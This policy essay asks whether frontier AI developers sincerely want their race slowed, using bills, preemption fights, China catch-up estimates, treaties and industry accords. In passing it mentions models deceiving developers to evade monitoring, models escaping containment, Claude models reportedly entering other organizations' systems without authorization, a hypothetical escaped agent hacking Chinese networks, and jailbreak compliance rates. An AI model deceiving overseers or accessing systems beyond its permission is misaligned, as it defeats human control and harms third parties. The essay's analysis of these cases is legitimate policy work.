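| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Laws on frontier AI, and state orders suspending a model | Outside evaluations, and blocking by court order |
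| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Evaluations and a government power to block models |

OpenAI's 2025 proposal is the hardest of these to reconcile with a wish to escape the race. It would have protected companies from state rules on frontier security if they voluntarily let a federal institute review their models. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Lehane as saying that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". A company that was racing reluctantly would have been giving up binding rules on its American rivals in exchange for a voluntary review, which would not restrain any rival that declined it.

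The ten-year moratorium offered even less. Senator Marsha Blackburn forced a vote on removing it, and the Senate removed it 99–1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Trump administration failed to get preemption into a second bill that year, and the president then signed an order to curtail state AI laws. Parekh notes that Amodei publicly fought preemption in 2025 because it included no federal law to replace the state rules. He was opposing a proposal under consideration at the time, and its defeat would have left Anthropic under more regulation than its passage.

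In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They argued for one clear national framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft's preemption would last three years and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would focus on state laws about developing models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but found its preemption too sweeping and thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own framework, with detailed preemption terms, the same week as the draft, while Altman was meeting congressional leaders.

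Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation and introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The bill's text, published as Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines four kinds of incident:

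- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

The sponsors still wanted a uniform standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) shows. Senate negotiators offered more in September, in a draft that combined preemption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

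OpenAI's position had also changed by then. On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. He said OpenAI would keep supporting state safety bills until Congress acted. He argued that AI capabilities had entered a new phase and that policy had to change too. The 2025 proposal would have exempted companies from state rules without imposing mandatory federal ones. Under the new position, state rules would stay until binding federal ones exist, which is what a developer worried about its American rivals should want.

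### The bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the July version of FRONTIER and found the draft much weaker.

Both bills required outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. The court would also have had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the court was not required to consider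 the harm of failing to block the model.

The draft would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it already was. It would have barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or deciding what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Hashim found some improvements over FRONTIER, including better security requirements and ways to deal with models that escape containment or automate AI research.

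The draft Anthropic gave lawmakers in private is awkward for the company because it was weaker than either of two essays Amodei had already written. In June he had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and in September he had asked the whole industry to slow down.

Anthropic had some reason to fear an arbitrary regulator. The Commerce Department had put export controls on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them only after a standoff. A company with that experience could sincerely want a court to check the government's decisions. But this fear does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the court should weigh the harm on only one side. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. A reluctant racer would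 normally worry about whether the rules could be enforced against everyone, since it needs them to hold back its rivals.

After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a federal floor and an agency able to stop a training run. To address the fear of arbitrary decisions, he asked for a defined administrative process, which would protect developers without making blocking so difficult. The essay is an improvement, but the company published it after critics had seen the draft. If Anthropic's next bill matches the essay, the October language will look like a drafting mistake.

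### Whether to wait for a federal law

Opponents of state AI bills often say they want regulation but think it should come from Congress. Uniform rules are easier to follow, and critics of SB 1047 worried that one state's tolerance for risk might not represent the country's. Salib, a law professor who is skeptical of most AI regulation, accepts that federal law is usually better. He still supported RAISE because its critics were comparing it with a federal law that nobody was offering.

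He observed that many of their objections would apply to almost any law. All laws contain some vague terms, all enforcers have limited staff, and the same fine hurts a small company more than a large one. Rejecting a state bill in favor of a federal one makes sense only if the critic can describe the better law and has reason to expect it from Congress. In June 2025 he saw little sign of either. He also pointed out that the first state law on catastrophic AI risk could not create a patchwork of conflicting laws, since it would be the only one, and suggested that later states could copy it.

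Events have supported him on the last point. The Great American AI Act borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws, according to DLA Piper, and Illinois passed a similar one. Lehane's description of the three state laws as a common baseline makes it harder to argue that they place conflicting demands on developers.

A company can have good reasons to prefer a federal law, but it should then publish a text it would accept, including the penalties, and lobby for that text as hard as it lobbied against the state bill. It should also support keeping state laws in force until the federal duties take effect, and letting a regulator tighten those duties as AI improves. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, made a similar point about Anthropic's draft, arguing that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

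OpenAI met none of these conditions in March 2025. By September 2026 it had met the condition about leaving state laws in place, but its framework still left the thresholds and the assessors largely to others. Anthropic has published a more complete proposal, although its October draft did not meet the condition about tightening the rules.

### Election money and the federal bills of December 2026

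Companies and their leaders can also try to change who votes on the bills. Anthropic's $20 million for the pro-regulation committee Public First Action is stronger evidence of sincerity than an endorsement, because the money could help elect legislators who would regulate Anthropic. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the political action committee of a president whose administration repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, but because the gift was personal, it is much weaker evidence about OpenAI.

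The November 2026 elections made legislation more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won both houses of Congress and full control of six more states. A company that endorses a bill is now more likely to have to obey it.

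*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal bills on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
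| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Requires approval first | Must meet government safety standards, and the government can block it |
| Direct limits on the speed of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would create the kind of licensing that Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith requested in 2023. Schiff had said in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". He wanted a law requiring independent monitors at every AI company.

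The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for on November 30. It would put evaluators inside companies and let them test models before the companies used them internally, as Amodei wanted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", an authority missing from OpenAI's call for evolving limits. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

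Schiff introduced MONITOR on December 3, and the SAFE AI draft appeared the same week. It is too early to conclude much from which companies have endorsed them. The most obvious flaw in the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A company that thinks recursive self-improvement is already beginning has good reason to ask for an earlier date.

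In July 2026 Schiff and Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced another bill, on how antitrust law applies when developers share information about the risks of frontier models. It could remove one obstacle to voluntary coordination, but it appears to cover sharing information and not agreements to slow down, so it would solve only part of the problem that developers describe. Developers would also give up very little by supporting it.

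On September 23, the same day Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much stricter bill. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Amodei rejects even a pause, so a permanent ban goes well beyond anything he has requested.

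Rejecting the Sanders bill is weak evidence about a developer's sincerity. A developer that races reluctantly can want superintelligence to arrive slowly and safely without wanting to forbid it forever. Supporting the bill in September would not have been strong evidence either, when senators said that neither it nor the AI bills from John Kennedy and Josh Hawley were moving, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

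### Laws that leave Chinese developers free

The main defense for opposing these bills is that a state or federal law would hold a company back while its Chinese rivals kept going. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument briefly in September 2026, in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

The defense is consistent with sincere concern if the law would shrink the American lead so much that China could overtake. It is therefore a weak argument against SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, which let companies train as fast as before. It is stronger against a long pause, and strongest against a permanent ban like the one Sanders proposed, because any lead would eventually run out.

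US law can also reach some foreign companies. The July version of FRONTIER defined deployment as making a model available to a third party "in interstate or foreign commerce". On its face, that definition could include a large enough Chinese company selling to American customers. It would not control how the company trained its models in China.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would hold back Chinese developers too. Chinese companies use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and algorithms that American companies discovered. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China is about four to eight months behind in raw capability, but would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped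 completely.

Those estimates allow a rough calculation of when China would catch up. Let L be the American lead, measured in months of normal American progress. A law cuts American progress to a fraction s of its normal speed, while Chinese progress runs at a fraction c of the normal American speed. China catches up after L/(c − s) months.

Suppose the United States leads China by six months. If American progress stopped and China took a year to catch up, China would be moving at half the normal American speed. Suppose also that China's speed rises steadily from that half speed to the full American speed as American progress returns to normal.

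| American speed under the law | Catch-up time if China's speed never changes | Catch-up time if China depends on American work |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | 48 months |

Under these assumptions, China's dependence doubles the time available, whatever the size of the slowdown. A company that wanted to keep at least three months of the lead would have half that time, but a law that halved the speed of development could still stay in force for a year.

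Anthropic supports the premise of this argument. It says distillation and evasion of export controls have kept Chinese AI close behind, and that stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then depend less on American progress, so an American law would slow it less, but the United States would have a bigger lead. If that lead were 18 months and China's progress did not depend on America's at all, a law that halved the speed of American development could stay in force for three years before China caught up.

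Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a different Chinese strategy: accept a lag of a year or two in models, use smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep the gap from growing to four or five years, and try to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster. If that is right, a modest slowdown at the frontier would affect the race less than the defense assumes.

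Lifland and colleagues give other reasons to start with domestic rules. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants safe AI, and experience with them would help the United States design an international agreement. American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they rushed to build a superhuman model, China could obtain it soon afterwards. Improving security during a slowdown might even leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous stage.

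Their estimates could be wrong, and they accept that domestic pacing could gain only about a year if China does not follow. They would let American companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A developer that sincerely fears China could ask for the same exception as an amendment, with limits that loosen once Chinese models come within a stated number of months of American ones. If it still opposes a bill with that clause, the Chinese threat was probably not its main objection.

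Some companies have also opposed a measure that would have restrained Chinese competitors. In a July 2026 letter, more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the Trump administration to preserve access to open-weight models, which anyone can download. They argued that restrictions would concentrate power and hurt small businesses that rely on cheap Chinese models. Those concerns are legitimate, but a company that signed the letter would find it harder to cite Chinese competition as its reason for opposing rules at home. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

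The table compares the developers' positions on each law or proposal. Companies do not comment on every one, so a company missing from a row may have supported that law or proposal, opposed it or had no view.

| Law or proposal | Developers' positions | Changes and stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | OpenAI opposed it. Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta "Concerns". Anthropic was neutral on the final text. Musk supported it. | Anthropic moved from "Support If Amended" to neutral. Amodei later said that laws written so early risked missing the real dangers. |
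| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic supported it. Meta approved after the legislature had passed it. | OpenAI praised it in July 2026 as part of a common baseline. |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Anthropic supported it. Trade groups representing Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it. | OpenAI praised it in July 2026 for the same reason. |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Anthropic was the first major laboratory to endorse it. | OpenAI praised it nine days after the governor signed it. |
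| Preemption without binding federal duties, 2025 | OpenAI asked for protection from state rules in return for voluntary review. Anthropic opposed preemption with no federal law in its place. | By September 2026 OpenAI supported state bills until Congress acted, citing the growth in AI capabilities. |
| Preemption with federal duties, 2026 | OpenAI proposed it in June. Anthropic included it in its October draft. | Anthropic called its own wording imprecise, and in November Amodei asked for a federal floor that lets states go further. |
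| Government power to block models, 2026 | Anthropic asked for it in June. | Anthropic's October draft required a court order. In November Amodei wanted an agency to have the power, with a defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. |
| Restrictions on open-weight models, 2026 | Meta and Microsoft signed a letter against them. Anthropic did not sign, and opposed a blanket ban. | The signatories cited concentration of power and the needs of small businesses. Amodei preferred mandatory tests for open and closed models alike. |
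| Ban on superintelligence, Sanders bill, 2026 | Amodei rejects stopping AI development in general. | He says that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that stopping would forgo great benefits. |

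## Treaties, accords and the governments that cite the race

Governments have given developers that blame China for their speed very few international rules to support. The main treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, barely addresses the training of new models. The European Union's AI Act carries penalties and covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, but a company can avoid it by keeping a model off the European market. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) says numerous AI companies have done this. Most of the other texts are declarations and pledges with no legal force.

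| Text | Date | What it binds | United States | China | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | September 2024 | States that ratify it | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Cannot sign |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Nobody | Endorsed | Endorsed | A text for governments |
| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | Sets no limits on AI | Agreed | Agreed | Between governments |
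| White House Accord | September 2026 | Nobody | Organized it | Not involved | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Nobody | Not signed | Not signed | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others |

The United States and China accepted the New Delhi declaration and the incident channel, neither of which would slow a developer in either country. Eighty-six countries signed the declaration, which calls for secure and trustworthy AI but contains no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

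### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on September 5, 2024. States that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and assess and manage its risks. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they judge incompatible with those values.

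The obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each state can apply the same obligations or address the risks in another way. Article 3 excludes national defense and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

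Most of the AI race falls under those exemptions. A company that trains a larger model, or uses an unreleased model to build the next one, is doing research and development. Military AI, which American officials often cite as the reason to hurry, is outside the treaty altogether.

The first signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel, Norway and the European Union, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have done so. The Biden administration signed for the United States, which has not ratified it. McBride and Thierer complain that the convention and similar efforts offer broad principles with little clarity about how to carry them out. Even full ratification would not have slowed any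 training run, so a company's view of the convention is almost no evidence of its view of the race.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, sets out four layers of control for companies to adopt, according to Mascellino. A company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems in them. Unintended access was a recent concern. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

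The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

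Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who campaigns for pacing, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who disagrees with it, both signed the accord. If people with opposite views of the race can sign, an observer can infer very little about a signer's view from the signature.

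The companies' next steps will be more informative. The accord says its measures may eventually become law. A company that wants its rivals held to the same standard could ask Congress to write the four layers into a statute now, with a fine for missed deadlines. It could also name its auditor and publish the findings, which would put some pressure on the other five to do the same.

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Developers committed to disclose known risks and to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All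 signatories agreed to work on common evaluation methods, publish non-sensitive findings and share warnings of serious incidents.

The most demanding promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, so it requires nothing in a country whose authorities have done neither.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies on November 9. A day later, the Dutch government's list had nine countries, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, with Japan's Sakana AI missing. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification", which an agreement between rivals would need most, but doesn't explain who would verify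 what.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so a general dislike of auditors does not explain why they did not sign. They may have wanted to follow their own government, or to avoid promising to obey standards set abroad. Signing would have required little of them, so their absence counts slightly against them. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve slightly more credit for the shutdown promise than for the rest, because it covers internal use, where recursive self-improvement would happen. But no outsider can yet check that the shutdown mechanisms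 work, and the companies decide when to use them.

### The United States

Early in his second term, Trump issued an executive order on January 23, 2025, directing officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The AI Action Plan followed in July and described a race for global dominance. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, spoke at the New Delhi summit about "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

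A government that says it wants to dominate and then rejects shared limits is being consistent, since by its own account it is racing willingly, or is at least determined to keep its lead. In September 2026, Bessent instead presented American speed as a response to Chinese speed, saying that the United States could not pause because China would not. If that is the real obstacle, the obvious next step is to ask China on what terms it would pause.

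The administration had an opportunity that same month, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and said Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements.

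A hotline between Washington and Beijing is worth having because it could prevent an accidental war. If an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into Chinese networks, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking it for an attack. But even governments that want to race would want to avoid such a war, so a hotline is weak evidence that either one wants to slow down. It could still make a later agreement easier, because officials who report incidents to each other learn how the other side investigates them.

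The United States can also win China's support for an international text when it tries. In 2026 every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed nonbinding principles backed by Washington. The principles favor light regulation and advise governments against creating new regulatory agencies. The administration was therefore willing to pursue AI diplomacy, and used it to discourage the kind of institution that could restrain developers.

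McBride and Thierer defend the American position more fully. They argue that countries cheat on agreements when their security is at stake and that treaties will never bind authoritarian states. They doubt that nations with different values could agree on what "safe" means, when people within one country often cannot. Checking compliance would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which they think companies and governments would refuse to give. They conclude that the United States would be "foolish" to accept formal limits.

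Someone who fears the race could believe all of that, but McBride and Thierer do not present themselves as reluctant. They treat American dominance as good for the United States and other countries, so perfect inspections would answer only part of their objection. They also thought in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. A government that agrees with them about the danger has little reason to want a slowdown, whatever China does. Bessent's argument makes sense only for a government that thinks a pause would be worthwhile.

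The Arms Control Association reports that American policy has become more cautious since 2025. The incident channel and the accord fit that description, but neither limits development. The administration has also not made China an offer that would test whether the Chinese refusal Bessent described is real.

### China

China speaks much more warmly about AI governance than the United States does. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. On his Washington visit Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity.

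China is behind in AI and has its own reasons to ask for global rules. A slowdown could give it time to catch up, and an organization based in Shanghai would give it influence over the standards. China presented the organization mainly as a way to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and did not propose inspectors with access to its most advanced laboratories. Endorsing such an organization therefore reveals about as much about sincerity as OpenAI's 2023 endorsement of an IAEA-style agency did.

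China has meanwhile put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and its armed forces buy commercial AI systems, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The paper also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In US government tests using a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, so it had reason to choose unflattering figures. Even so, the figures suggest that Chinese developers have done less about safety than one would expect from Xi's language.

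China's record on inspection is mixed, like that of the United States. As nuclear-armed states, both let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. Both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and admit international inspectors to declared chemical sites, so neither rejects foreign inspectors on principle. McBride and Thierer point out that China refused to sign even a nonbinding blueprint for responsible military use of AI.

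Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to blunt the American advantage. He may be right, but a Chinese official could say much the same about American proposals that would leave the United States ahead. China could answer the suspicion by offering to open one large data center to foreign inspectors if the United States did the same. If Washington refused, that would count against the American version of the race argument.

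### Britain and the United Nations

Britain cannot end the AI race between the United States and China, but it can propose rules to both through the G20. After the Paris meeting, it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes that the compact cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will hold the G20 presidency, so it could bring the compact to the United States and China, which are both G20 members but are missing from the Paris Call.

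Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter (2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. That order weakens the proposal as evidence of concern, because Parliament could require London-based Google DeepMind to disclose risks and accept independent checks without waiting for other countries. These requirements are mild, and American states already impose some of them, which weakens Burnham's possible reply that a company can move its researchers abroad. That reply would also be a race argument, made by a country that fears losing a laboratory.

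UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on November 23 for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Guterres cannot bind any state, but his deadline makes the call more useful than most as a test, because anyone can check in November 2027 which governments have proposed terms for the framework.

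### Export controls and calls for coordination

Anthropic asks for both coordination with China and tighter controls on the chips Chinese companies can buy. In its paper of May 14, 2026, the company argued for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also supported safety discussions with Chinese experts "when possible", and expected them to go best if the United States had a large advantage.

Three weeks later, the company wrote in *When AI Builds Itself* that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had. Goldstein points out that the word "China" never appears in that analysis, though no global pause could work without Beijing. Amodei has since combined the two requests in one step of his pacing plan, and in November he applauded the White House for setting up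 the hotline.

A reluctant racer could hold both positions partly because the controls give the United States considerable leverage. China has little incentive to negotiate if it expects to draw level soon. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

A lead also gives developers time for safety work. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would release models without proper checks and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

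Finally, chip controls restrain China without requiring trust in an authoritarian government. Anthropic expects the Chinese Communist Party to use advanced AI for surveillance and repression on a scale that human enforcers could never manage. Someone who believes that may reasonably refuse to rely on Beijing's promises.

There is also a good case that the policy aims at victory. Leverage is useful only if the United States is willing to give something up in return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing is worth 2.5 points to China if it can buy American chips and 1 point if it cannot, and that a treaty that slows both countries and restores the supply of chips is worth 2 points. China would reject that treaty while it could buy chips freely, but would accept it under the controls.

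Now suppose the controls stay in place after China signs. The treaty then keeps China in second place indefinitely and is worth, say, 0.8 points to it, so China prefers to race. It would sign only if it feared a catastrophe enough to raise the treaty's value above 1. Insisting on keeping export controls therefore makes sense as an opening position for a government that wants a deal, but making them a permanent condition makes a deal much less likely.

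Anthropic's paper also gives reasons for wanting the lead that are unrelated to slowing down. Democracies would set the world's rules for AI, gain a military advantage and could get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. However, the company limits its aim to a "near-term" lead and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won.

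Amodei's September essay came closer to mutual restraint. ABC News reported that he described several possible agreements with China, from the most feasible to the hardest. The first would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent.

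Such a speed limit would bind Anthropic along with its Chinese rivals, which is hard to explain if the company wants only to win. It would also leave the United States ahead. Anthropic's positions look most like those of a racer that fears both a catastrophe and a Chinese victory, and will accept restraint as long as the United States keeps its lead. More specific terms would show how much restraint it would accept.

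| Term of the agreement | Suggests mutual restraint | Suggests victory |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | They ease in stages as inspectors confirm that China is complying | They stay or tighten whatever China does |
| Speed limits | They start on the same day for both countries | They start with China, or exempt what American companies already have |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit data centers in both countries | Inspectors visit only Chinese ones |
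| China draws level | The limits continue | The limits lapse |
| Use of the time gained | Mostly safety work, with results shared | Mostly military or commercial advantage |

A developer could insist on keeping the American lead because it sincerely fears the Chinese government. Its reason for racing would be honest, but it could no longer say that competition itself was the problem. The same questions apply to both governments. A Chinese proposal that lifted the export controls on the first day and admitted inspectors years later would be an attempt to catch up.

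### What a company can do for a treaty it cannot sign

Only states can sign a treaty, but a company can lobby its own government for one, endorse a particular text and accept inspection before anyone requires it.

Altman and Amodei have lobbied in public, most visibly at the UN Security Council, and both joined the Paris discussions by video along with Microsoft's Brad Smith. They most need to persuade the US government, which had announced that it rejected global governance seven months before they spoke at the UN. In Washington, Amodei has made more precise requests about chips, the subject of the three bills he backed by name, than about a treaty. If he put equal effort into coordination, he would give officials draft clauses on speed limits and inspection, and say which of Anthropic's own activities they would restrict.

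OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed the Paris Call, a declaration with no enforceable terms. More demanding texts exist, including a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A company that finds such a draft too strict could publish the changes that would win its support, just as companies propose amendments to bills.

Accepting inspection requires the most from a company. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. Amodei's plan would give them offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He added that his company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, which makes it harder for OpenAI to cite either as a reason for delay. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord, a weaker commitment because it does not guarantee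 the same daily access.

To reassure the Chinese government, an American developer could invite evaluators approved by both governments, since evaluators chosen by the company would not be enough. They could start by checking something narrow, such as whether a training run had stopped. The developer would probably need the US government's permission, and it would have to protect its model weights from the visitors. Publicly requesting that permission would be useful evidence of sincere concern about the race, even if the US government refused.

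DeepSeek and Moonshot AI signed neither the White House Accord nor the Paris Call. The White House invited only American companies, and Chinese companies have less freedom than American ones to sign foreign declarations or lobby their government in public. Their absence is therefore weaker evidence of what they want than Google's or Meta's absence from the Paris Call.

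## The objection that regulation serves the companies that ask for it

A company may want a rule because it will hurt competitors. If a law costs the leading AI developers little and smaller ones a great deal, a leading developer that enjoys the race has as much reason to support it as one that fears the race. On this view, any profit-seeking company in the leaders' position would make the requests they have made since 2023, from licenses to limits on the pace of development, so the requests don't show whether the companies are sincere.

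### Why companies seek rules

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He argued that American oil refiners had sought import quotas instead of cash because every new refinery would have claimed a share of the cash. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

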